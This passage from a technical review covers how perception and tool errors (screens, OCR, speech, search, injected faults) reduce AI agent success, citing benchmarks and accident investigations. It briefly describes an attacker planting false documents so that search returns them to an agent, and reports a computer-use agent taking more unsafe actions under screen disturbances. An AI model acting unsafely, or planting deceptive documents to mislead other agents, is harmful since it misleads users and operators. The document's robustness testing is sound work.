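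The "true" input can also be wrong. *Decide Before You Move* (2026) compares a detector with supposedly perfect labels from a set of annotated buildings. The robot found clocks in 34% of attempts with the detector but in only 28% with the labels. In one building, the labels had no category for clocks, although the scoring data did. The robot failed all 57 attempts there with the labels but succeeded in 32 with the detector. A tester who finds a negative oracle gap should check the labels before concluding that errors help.

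| Source | Task | True perception | Estimated perception | Oracle gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yenamandra and colleagues | Find and move an object, all skills learned | 14.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Chang and colleagues | Household tasks with a partner | 57% | 30% | 27 |
| *Stairway to Success* | Find an object | – | – | 4.9 |
| *StopWatch* | Find an object | about 92% | about 70% | 22.0 |
| *Decide Before You Move* | Find a clock | 28% | 34% | −6 |

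These figures don't form a trend, because the tasks, buildings and robots differ. Better detectors have narrowed the gap within particular systems, but there is no sign that it has closed in general. A better planner can widen the gap, because a robot that makes few planning mistakes has more successes to lose when its perception fails. Most of these results come from simulators, and simulated scores may not predict real ones. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) found broadly similar results for GPT-6 Astra in simulated and real tasks, with three trials of each.

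### What testing left out before three accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one of these angle-of-attack sensors at a time, although the aircraft had two. Indonesia's accident investigators found that an earlier repair had left the sensor involved in the first crash miscalibrated by about 21 degrees.

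Boeing had used a simulator to check whether pilots could handle an unwanted MCAS command, according to a 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Boeing reproduced the tail movement that MCAS would cause, but not the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. A false angle reading can also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these. The NTSB found that the crews on the accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

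Boeing had therefore tested the effect of a fault without simulating the fault itself. A simulated sensor failure would probably have led Boeing to change the design. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the NTSB's recommendation that safety assessments consider how all the alerts from a failure could affect the pilots' response.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber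 had programmed it to do so to avoid reacting to false alarms.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised drivers. It did not blame testing with clean inputs, but a test that gave the planner the true label and position of every object could not have revealed that changing labels disrupted the prediction.

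In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The most detailed public account is a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, rather than an official investigation. The two firms found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to move out of traffic. Cruise also blamed the collision-detection software in its recall notice to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

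Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, testers would probably never see one in ordinary driving. They could instead deliberately give the software the wrong collision type and check whether the car stays still. Such a test might have prevented the dragging, though this is an inference and not one of the report's findings.

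In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which relies on cameras. The inquiry covers whether the software can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. It followed four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

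## Misread screens, documents, speech and search results

Office agents also depend on perception. They read screens, scanned documents, speech transcripts and search results, each of which can introduce different errors. A tester can again compare performance on the same tasks with correct inputs and with the inputs the agent would actually receive, although it is hard to say what the correct input for a screen would be.

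### Screens

A harness can show an agent a web page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. HTML is the page's source code, which is complete but often very long. The accessibility tree is a shorter outline that browsers build for screen readers and similar aids. In an example from *TimeWarp* (2026), one line of the tree describes item 12 as a clickable link named "Preferences".

An agent with the tree can click the link by giving its number, but an agent with a screenshot has to find the link in the image and output the coordinates of a point on it, a step called grounding. The harness then converts the coordinates to a position on the real screen and clicks there. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) reports that task success rose roughly linearly with grounding accuracy.

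*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) separates grounding errors, where the model picks the right target but misses it, from misunderstandings of what the screen shows. In both cases the screenshot is accurate and the mistake happens inside the model, so neither is strictly an upstream error. But a screenshot can be out of date. *Tactile* (2026) lists stale observations among the causes of failed steps, along with ambiguous targets, faulty coordinate conversion and applications that don't respond.

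Agents tend to do better with the accessibility tree than with screenshots. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) reports substantially higher success with the tree. In *EntWorld* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the tree also beat screenshots overall, and using both worked best. These comparisons don't show whether the strongest current models still need the tree. One of *EntWorld*'s best results, 53.7%, came from a 32-billion-parameter model with extra training.

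However, the accessibility tree is not a fully reliable description of the screen. It is often incomplete in older business software, and *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many websites don't fully follow the accessibility guidelines. A simple version of the tree also doesn't show that a pop-up is blocking the buttons behind it, so an agent may keep trying to click them.

Test designers can make the tree cleaner than it would be in use. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) simulates a patient-records system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. Its tree gives every control a stable identifier, which real systems of this kind usually don't expose. The benchmark also leaves out login checks and session timeouts. Even so, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, completed only 36.3% of the 135 tasks, so unreliable screens can't explain most of the failures.

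Some newer benchmarks give agents only screenshots. The main test in *OS-Omni* (2026) does this to match what a person would see, and provides the accessibility tree only for other purposes, such as debugging. Grounding errors, such as misidentifying a button's location, therefore lower its main scores, but the scores don't show by how much.

### Pop-ups, layout changes and lost connections

A screen can also change while the agent is working. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. Each agent had three attempts at a task, with at most ten steps per attempt, and the task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The four agents in the table all used GPT-5.5 in different harnesses.

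| Agent | Tasks | Solved, clean (%) | Solved, disturbed (%) | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6 | 71.4 | 14.2 | 17% |
| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 43% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | 40.0 | 25.7 | 14.3 | 36% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 40.0 | 8.6 | 31.4 | 79% |

The first three agents lost almost the same number of points but very different shares of their successes. The two phone agents used the same model and each solved 14 of 35 tasks under clean conditions, but with disturbances one solved nine and the other three. The difference must come from their harnesses or from chance, which can have a large effect in such a small sample.

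Timing disturbances, such as slow loading or an incoming call, did the most harm, removing 35% of successes. Misleading or contradictory content removed 27%, controls that behaved unexpectedly removed 23%, and changes in appearance removed only 16%. A blurred, grey screen had almost no effect. These agents apparently coped better with a screen that was hard to read than with one that changed between the screenshot and the click.

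Disturbances also led to more dangerous behaviour. For Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, the share of runs with at least one unsafe action rose from 1.4% to 21.4%.

The drops in task success don't predict how much success rates would fall in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues added a disturbance to every task in the second condition, while an office worker may go an hour without a pop-up. The ten-step limit is also tight for an agent that has to use some steps to close windows, although people who tried a sample of the tasks finished within it. On the other hand, counting the best of three attempts hides failures, since an agent that succeeds once in three tries gets full credit. Both model makers have since released stronger models, whose success rates may drop less.

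In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied nine everyday faults to the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, and examined how UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised for screens, behaved. It clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering anything it needed, and after the screen resolution changed, it clicked beside its targets. When another program minimised a window, the model attributed the change to its own last action. When the network was down from the start, it kept trying to load pages.

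The lost connection resembles the silent errors of earlier sections, because the model acted as if the computer was working and never checked. Sun and colleagues added a second component that checks the environment before the agent starts. Other teams have built similar tests for phones and websites. In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that agents performed substantially worse when Android phones showed permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts. *StressWeb* (2026) pairs clean websites with versions that have scrambled layouts, pop-ups or buttons that fail.

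### Documents

Traditional text-recognition systems work in stages: they find the blocks of text, recognise the characters in each and put the blocks in order. Many newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes an image of the page and writes out the text piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes a reply.

When a traditional OCR system makes a mistake, it typically confuses or drops characters, which often leaves a visibly garbled word. A vision-language model may instead skip a passage or write fluent text that isn't on the page. According to *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), this can happen when the image loses fine detail, the layout is complex, or mistakes accumulate over a long page.

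*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts in which some characters had been altered. All five strayed further from the printed characters than two traditional systems did, which suggests that the models partly wrote likely text rather than the text on the page. Such a model might replace an unusual supplier's name on an invoice with a more common one, and the result would look normal to the invoice agent.

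Engineers often grade text recognition by the share of characters it gets wrong. On an invoice of 1,000 characters, reading 1,480 as 7,480 gives an error rate of 0.1%. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) raises the same concern about historical documents, where a low error rate can hide words with a different meaning or text the model has added.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how text-recognition errors affect answers. Its benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages from textbooks, contracts, newspapers and other documents. A search function finds two passages for each question, and a language model answers from them. Zhang and colleagues ran the questions on hand-corrected text and on the output of several recognisers. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to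 100.

| Source of the text | All questions | Plain text | Tables | Charts | Reading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by hand | 36.1 | 45.0 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (vision-language model) | 31.1 | 40.6 | 31.1 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| MinerU (works in stages) | 30.0 | 41.4 | 28.5 | 9.3 | 17.8 |
| GOT (single smaller model) | 24.6 | 35.3 | 22.9 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

With the best recogniser, the score is five points, or 14%, lower than with perfect text. The losses vary more between kinds of question than the overall figures show. MinerU can't read charts and loses most of its score on questions about them, but it loses almost nothing on questions that require joining paragraphs in the right order. The vision-language model does better on charts but loses half its score on reading order. A company should therefore test a recogniser on its own documents.

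Here too, character-level accuracy did not reliably predict how well search would work. Marker, another system, produced text that differed more from the true text than MinerU's did, but the search function found more of the evidence in Marker's version.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues separated content errors from formatting differences, such as a table in HTML instead of Markdown. Severe content errors cut the performance of most search methods and language models by nearly half. Formatting differences mainly affected tables, formulas and charts, and harmed a larger language model less. A better model can work around an awkward format, but it can't recover a digit the recogniser got wrong unless the right value appears elsewhere.

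The language models used for the main table were small and are now old, and they scored low even with perfect text. *DocScope* (2026) tested newer models on long documents, giving them progressively more of the evidence. Supplying the correct pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and Qwen3-VL-235B's by 11.6. Marking the right region of each page added little. Supplying the relevant facts as text produced the largest gain and brought Sonnet to 92.0%. So for a strong model in May 2026, finding the right page was a smaller problem than extracting the right fact from it.

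### Speech

A spoken request can reach an agent through a pipeline, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript for a text model, or directly as audio that the model processes itself. Both kinds of system have trouble with names, file paths and numbers.

In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed only how the agent received its instructions. For 351 desktop tasks from OSWorld, they used recordings of people recruited through the online platform Prolific and an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash. For 60 command-line tasks, they used synthetic speech and an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna.

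| Instructions | Desktop tasks solved (%) | Command-line score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 61.8 | 40.8 |
| Text reworded for speaking | – | 36.4 |
| Speech, transcribed by Parakeet | 56.3 | 24.2 |
| Speech, transcribed by Whisper | 56.1 | – |
| Speech, processed by Gemini | 58.9 | 40.8 |

On the desktop tasks, speech lowered scores by 2.9 to 6.3 points, depending on the recogniser. On the command line, it lowered them by 16.6 points with Parakeet and not at all with Gemini. The agent lost about four points with the reworded text alone, without any audio, so about four points of Parakeet's loss may come from the rewording and the other twelve from mishearing. Scores varied by about three points between rounds, so the agent may have scored higher with Gemini than with the reworded text by chance.

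These instructions are long (the median command-line recording lasts almost two minutes), and the speakers read them from scripts. Chiba and colleagues acknowledge that real users would probably leave out or paraphrase a file path.

The share of wrong words in a transcript, the usual measure of its quality, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the agent's results. The correlation was 0.47 for a measure of whether the transcript preserved the details that the task depends on. But more accurate details don't always improve the agent's results. When a second model repaired names and technical terms in Parakeet's transcripts, the estimated task value that survived rose from 33% to 55%, yet the agent's score on the same 50 tasks stayed at about 23%. On 15 tasks chosen because the agent's files contained many relevant terms, the score rose from 41% to 52%.

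Accents and noise add to these losses, though not equally for every system. In the customer-service tests by Ray and colleagues, background noise lowered the average success of three voice systems on the shop tasks by 4 points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and accents by 10. Accents lowered the success of xAI's system by 18 points and Google's by only one. Because the accents came from synthetic voices, these figures are only a rough guide to how well the systems would work for real speakers. Ray and colleagues also reviewed 48 failures on tasks that most systems had completed with clear audio. The agent's transcription errors accounted for 16 and logical errors for another 16.

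*EVA-Bench* (2026) reports larger differences. Accents and noise together lowered task completion by 4.5 points in one pipeline and by 31.4 in another. The two pipelines with the largest drops, both about 31 points, used different language models (GPT-5.4 and its smaller version) but the same recogniser, Nova-3. This suggests the recogniser is the weak component, although a test that swapped only the recogniser would be better evidence. But *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) describes a test of spoken tool requests in which performance changed only modestly with the noise level.

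A transcript can also be out of date. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), some speakers corrected themselves mid-request. A pipeline that used Whisper to transcribe speech handled 18% of these requests correctly, compared with 59% for a direct speech system with the same underlying language model. Whisper sometimes finished the transcript before the correction arrived, so the language model acted on the original request.

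In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), the four systems that completed the most tasks all process speech directly. Many of the lower-ranked pipelines, which transcribe speech first, used an older language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the transcript. With the best recognisers, the gap is now small for an agent that takes dictated instructions, but in April 2026 it was still large for the live telephone conversations in Sierra's tests.

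### Search

A search engine ranks documents by how well they match a query, not by whether they are true. The traditional method, BM25, looks for the query's words and gives more weight to rare ones. Another method uses an embedding model to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's, so it can match a passage that uses different words. Either method can rank the document the agent needs too low for the agent to see it.

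Live search services also fail outright. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), which describes a research system with two backup search providers, reports that the first provider failed on 35.1% of 17,125 queries and that the backups answered all but 382 of the failed queries. Backup providers can therefore handle most explicit failures, but they don't help when a search returns the wrong pages.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses 830 difficult questions to measure the effect of imperfect search. Every agent searches the same fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Annotators spent more than 400 hours checking that the collection contains the evidence for each question, which averages about six documents. Most of the other documents look relevant but don't help.

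| Model | Correct documents supplied (%) | Best embedding search (%) | BM25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 35.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3 | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | – | 70.1 | 55.9 |

GPT-4.1's oracle gap is 58 points with embedding search and 79 with BM25, but the search engine is only partly responsible for the gap. With the same embedding search, GPT-5 answered twice as many questions as GPT-4.1. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and found 79% of the evidence, while GPT-4.1 made 9 and found 37%. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, so even an excellent engine could have helped it only a little.

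Each search returned five documents, and the harness showed the agent only the first 512 tokens (short pieces of text) of each. For 13.5% of the questions, this limit removed the answer from every document that contained it. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that BM25, a keyword search method, can supply most of the evidence an agent needs when it has better settings and returns more results per search.

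Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that search the document files directly with command-line tools instead of a search engine. *AtlasNav* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna answered 87.35% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions correctly with this approach. Its oracle gap is at most 12.65 points, because its score with the correct documents can't exceed 100%.

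This may be too optimistic a picture of search on the open web. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the test with the same questions but a collection of 553 million documents, more than 5,000 times as many as in the original. Other researchers had assembled this larger collection for a different purpose. Small collections can also be hard to search, as the results for the bank's 698 documents in τ-Knowledge showed.

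### Missing and misleading evidence

An oracle gap combines the harm from missing evidence with the harm from misleading evidence. If a search misses a supplier's new price list, the agent can search again or admit that it doesn't know, but if the search returns last year's list under this year's title, the agent has an answer and no reason to doubt it. Similarly, text recognition can skip a line or invent one, and a speech recogniser can drop a word or change it.

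A test that supplies only the correct documents doesn't show how an agent handles missing documents or false ones. To test these problems separately, a tester could run the agent with some of the correct documents removed, and then with all of them present alongside false ones.

Agents don't always recognise that evidence is missing. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 with BM25 search answered 14.6% of questions correctly, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 69 percentage points. With accuracy that low, most of the difference must be overconfidence. For GPT-5, also using BM25, the difference was 13.5 points.

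Misleading evidence can leave an agent worse off than no evidence. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model that could call tools such as text recognition and object detection while answering questions about images. They asked the model for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%.

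Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 tool calls to find out how often a false output led the agent to a wrong answer, and had another vision-language model judge whether each output was correct. In 309 cases the output was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases, or 13.9%. This estimate is rough, because two runs of the automatic judgement disagreed on 35% of the calls about whether the output could be checked or was correct.

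The model was much more vulnerable to a direct contradiction. Liu and colleagues showed it images of clearly visible objects, along with a made-up detector report. When the report confirmed the object, the model gave a 99% probability that the object was visible. With a false report that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 14%. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised it to only 46%.

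The result probably differs from the 13.9% because the made-up report denied the thing the question was about, while many ordinary tool errors concern details that don't affect the answer. Both results come from a fairly small open model, so they don't show how the strongest current models would behave.

An attacker can try to mislead an agent by publishing a false document that matches its likely queries. A search engine that ranks by relevance may return it alongside genuine documents, and several copies can look like independent confirmation. The unhelpful documents in *BrowseComp-Plus* are ordinary web pages that turned up in searches, so a high score there doesn't show that an agent can resist deliberate deception.

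### Which gaps are comparable

Only some of the gaps in the table are oracle gaps. The others come from tests that add artificial faults, change the model or supply only part of the missing information. Even the oracle gaps come from tasks of different difficulty, so they can't show that one kind of input is generally less reliable than another.

| Input | Source and system | True input | Real input | Gap (points) | Comparable as an oracle gap? |
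|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 in Self-Operating Computer | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 | No, the team added the faults |
| Document | Zhang and colleagues, best recogniser | 36.1 (F1) | 31.1 (F1) | 5.0 | In design, but F1 is not a success rate |
| Document | *DocScope*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 4.1 | Partly, the model still has to read the supplied pages |
| Speech | Chiba and colleagues, desktop tasks | 61.8% | 55.4–58.9% | 2.9–6.3 | Yes |
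| Speech | Chiba and colleagues, command line | 40.8% | 24.2–40.8% | 0–16.6 | Yes, but with synthetic speech |
| Speech | Ray and colleagues, clear audio | 85% | 31–51% | 34–54 | No, the text and voice models differ |
| Speech | *EVA-Bench*, accents and noise | – | – | 4.5–31.4 | No, both conditions use speech |
| Search | *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 with embedding search | 93.5% | 35.4% | 58.1 | Yes, for a 2025 model |
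| Search | *AtlasNav*, GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 87.35% | At most 12.65 | Upper limit only |
| Search | τ-Knowledge, five models from late 2025 | 32.7–39.7% | 12.9–25.5% | 7.2–21.9 | Yes |

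## Tests that break tools on purpose

A test with real components includes only the errors those components happen to make while it runs. Suppose a supplier database reports success for an update it never stored, once in every 10,000 calls. A tester who runs 200 invoices through the real system will probably not see this error. In fault injection, the tester deliberately corrupts an input or a tool's reply, rather than waiting for an error to occur, and records how the agent responds.

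Several research teams published tests in 2026 that deliberately break language-model agents' tools. In one, faults eliminated more than 90% of an agent's successes, while in another they barely reduced most agents' success. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the tests break, how often they break it and whether the agent gets any sign of the fault.

### How a tester injects a fault

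A tester who wants to corrupt the invoice agent's supplier lookup could proceed as follows.

1. Intercept the call. A small program called a wrapper sits between the agent and its tools, so the agent's request for a supplier's record reaches the wrapper first.
2. Choose a fault. The wrapper decides whether this call should go wrong, and how.
3. Alter the reply. For an explicit error, the wrapper returns a message such as "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable". For a silent error, it makes the real call and changes one field, such as the account number, before it passes the record on.
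4. Keep the task solvable. The tester leaves at least one route to the right result, for example by letting a second lookup return the true record.
5. Score the outcome. The tester runs the same task with and without the fault and compares the results.

The simplest method is to choose faults at random. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, gave every tool call a 20% chance of going wrong. Random faults resemble a bad network connection, but one agent may lose a crucial reply while another loses one it didn't need. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to several earlier tests, including Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026). *ReliabilityBench* borrows its method from chaos engineering, the practice of disabling parts of a running service to see whether the rest keeps working.

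Zhu and colleagues planned each fault in their own benchmark, ToolMaze, and set the false reply in advance, so every model reads the same words. When several tools can do the same job, an agent might by luck avoid the one planned to fail, so ToolMaze attaches the fault to the whole group. Whichever tool the agent calls first fails, and the others work normally.

For AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues tuned their noise to do as much harm as possible. If G is the noise generator, x is what the agent reads and θ is the generator's instructions, they looked for

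θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), provided the task stays solvable

where L is the performance lost by a strong reference agent A, such as OpenAI's o3. They then used the same instructions for every agent they tested.

Among these studies, Tian and colleagues describe the most thorough check that tasks can be solved. For each candidate task in ToolBench-X, a program followed the clean path and the intended recovery path, such as a retry or a comparison of sources, and both had to produce the reference answer. Of 1,250 candidates, 1,142 passed. Five reviewers also spent 800 hours on the candidates, partly to make sure that no prompt or error message gave the answer away. The team revised or regenerated 110 tasks and removed 144, which left 1,106.

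A score can also cover more than success or failure. Zhu and colleagues measure how often an agent recovers once it has met a fault, and how many calls it wastes. For a completed task, the share of calls wasted is 1 − c*/c, where c is the number of calls from the fault to the end and c* is the smallest number that would have been enough. An agent that needed four calls and made eight scores 0.5, and one that fails scores 1. Wang and colleagues define a stricter measure of success, which gives no credit for a right answer if noise misled the agent at any step. This excludes lucky answers, but it also fails an agent that follows a false reply for one step, then notices and corrects the mistake.

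### How much agents lose

The benchmarks use tasks of very different lengths. Wang and colleagues added noise to τ²-Bench and other existing tests, and ran each task four times. Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools, averaging five to eleven calls per task depending on difficulty. Most of Tian and colleagues' tasks involve four tools.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests seven models on tasks that need only one tool call. In one task, the agent looks up a metro route and should report 9 kilometres and 22 minutes. A wrapper around the tool may remove part of the reply, change a value or add a competing result, and the agent has to work out the original answer.

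| Benchmark | Agent | Faults | Clean (%) | With faults (%) | Points lost | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNoiseBench, on τ²-Bench | GPT-5.2 | Tool noise tuned to do harm | 81 | 61 | 20 | 75% |
| ToolMaze | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Explicit, transient | 77 | 49 | 28 | 64% |
| ToolMaze | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Explicit, permanent | 77 | 27 | 50 | 35% |
| ToolMaze | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Silent, transient | 77 | 6 | 71 | 7% |
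| ToolMaze | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Silent, permanent | 77 | 6 | 71 | 8% |
| ToolRobustBench | Average of seven models | Corrupted replies | 97.9 | 45.5 | 52.4 | 46% |
| ToolBench-X, 200 tasks | Five models | Five kinds of hazard | – | – | 35–50 | – |

In ToolMaze, silent errors did by far the most damage. Even when common sense was enough to spot the error and calling the tool again would have fixed it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only about 6% of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 7%.

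In AgentNoiseBench, by contrast, the most harmful tool noise was execution failure, an explicit error, which lowered the average score to 0.31. Incomplete and redundant replies did less harm, probably because agents could still pick out the useful facts. So silent errors aren't always worse than explicit ones. The harm from an explicit error depends largely on what the agent can do next. In ToolMaze, an error that a retry would fix lowered Sonnet's score by 28 points, while one that forced it to find another tool or stop lowered it by 50.

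Faults also changed which agent looked best. On clean τ²-Bench tasks, Qwen3-Max with extended reasoning led GPT-5.2 87% to 81%. With tool noise, GPT-5.2 led 61% to 56%. o3 fell only from 70% to 57%, keeping a larger share of its clean score than any other model. Wang and colleagues give o3 as their example of a reference agent, but the tuned noise apparently didn't depend on weaknesses peculiar to it.

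The timing of a fault matters too. Wang and colleagues tested four families of models, injecting noise early, midway or late in a task. For most models, noise in the middle did the most harm.

ToolRobustBench gives more detail about which corruptions do harm. Agents succeeded on 93% of tasks when the wrapper gave tools unfamiliar names, 46% when it renamed or rearranged the fields of a reply, and 14% when it removed information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average on corrupted replies, but it still fell from 100% to 56.8%.

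### Two faults at once

Real tasks can contain more than one fault. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs, such as a customer's contradictory request followed by a reply that contains several competing results. With two medium-severity faults, average success was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful fault alone. With two heavy faults, it was 20.0%, compared with 29.2%. A tester who measures faults one at a time and treats the worst result as the lowest success rate to expect will therefore be too optimistic.

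Zheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that faults interact. A rough calculation only partly supports this interpretation. If two faults act independently, the success rate with both should roughly equal the product of the rates with each fault alone. The reported averages imply single-fault success rates of 62.1% and 88.7% for the medium faults, and 29.2% and 72.2% for the heavy ones.

| Severity | More harmful fault alone | Other fault alone | Expected if independent | Observed with both |
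|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62.1% | 88.7% | 55% | 44.8% |
| Heavy | 29.2% | 72.2% | 21% | 20.0% |

The medium pairs did more harm than we would expect if the two faults acted independently, but the heavy pairs did about as much as expected. Each model had only 16 tasks for each pair and severity, and two of the ten combinations were slightly easier than the more harmful fault alone. The researchers don't interpret those exceptions as better robustness. An obvious second fault can help the agent notice that something is wrong, and the scores for heavy faults were already so low that they had little room to fall.

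### Telling the agent what is wrong

A large loss could mean that the corrupted tasks are too hard, or that agents can solve them but don't realise what has gone wrong. Tian and colleagues separated these explanations on their sample of 200 tasks. When an agent failed, they gave it either a brief description of the problem with its tools or ten more rounds of interaction with no description.

The description raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering 60–80% of the loss, while the extra rounds alone raised it by 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84% with the description and 52% with the extra rounds alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%. So for most failed tasks, the agents could have recovered but had misjudged the fault.

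In real use, nobody would supply the description. The experiment measures how much a correct diagnosis helps, but not how easily an agent could reach one. Models did try to recover, repeating the same call after their first failed call in 44–76% of runs and giving up immediately in fewer than 12%. But the best model and some of the weaker ones had similarly high retry rates, because retrying helps with some faults and wastes effort on others. Almost half of the failed runs ended after many further calls that didn't solve the problem.

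Average success in ToolBench-X ranged from 58% when the right value arrived in an unexpected form to 26% when something between the agent and the tool damaged the outgoing call. Tian and colleagues assigned a hazard to a task only if it suited the task's structure, so part of this gap may exist because the tasks with damaged calls were harder to begin with.

A general warning helps less than a specific description, but it can still change a score a lot. Zhu and colleagues ran ToolMaze with its standard instructions, which don't mention faulty tools, and with a second set that includes a warning. The second set tells the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and asks it to consider whether each reply makes sense.

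| Model | Instructions | Explicit, transient (%) | Explicit, permanent (%) | Silent, transient (%) | Silent, permanent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

With the warning, Sonnet almost matched its clean score of 77% on tasks with explicit errors that a retry would clear. Its earlier lower score on those tasks therefore reflected its behavior under one set of instructions more than its ability. Silent errors remained much harder, and both models failed more than half of the tasks that contained one, even with the warning.

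Zhu and colleagues also conclude that recovery from faults improves more slowly than ordinary tool use as models get larger. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points on clean tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. The six models come from four developers and differ in training as well as size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Why the Princeton study found almost no loss

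Rabanser and colleagues got a very different result. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and working with files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks in which other researchers had not found errors. Most models did nearly as well with injected faults as without. Of the 13 agents on Princeton's public results page, *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 12 kept at least 95% of their clean accuracy under faults, and the other kept 81%. Rewording the customer's request hurt each agent's performance at least as much as the faults did.

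The kind of fault explains part of the difference. Nine in ten of the Princeton faults were explicit errors: timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty replies. None was a complete, plausible reply with a wrong value, so no tool in this test would return 7,480 for a bill of 1,480.

The agents also met far fewer faults than the 20% rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the wrapper retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability

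0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

If the software follows the pseudocode, the agent receives a fault on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2.1%, of its calls. On a task with ten calls, it would meet at least one fault about 19% of the time, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it.

ToolMaze, in contrast, aims at least one fault at every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 64% of its clean score there when the errors were explicit and transient. If the same loss affected only 19% of tasks, it would keep

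0.81 + 0.19 × 0.64 = 0.93

This is close to the Princeton results, even though the calculation starts from one of ToolMaze's large losses. Much of the apparent conflict over explicit errors could therefore come from differences in how many tasks contain such errors.

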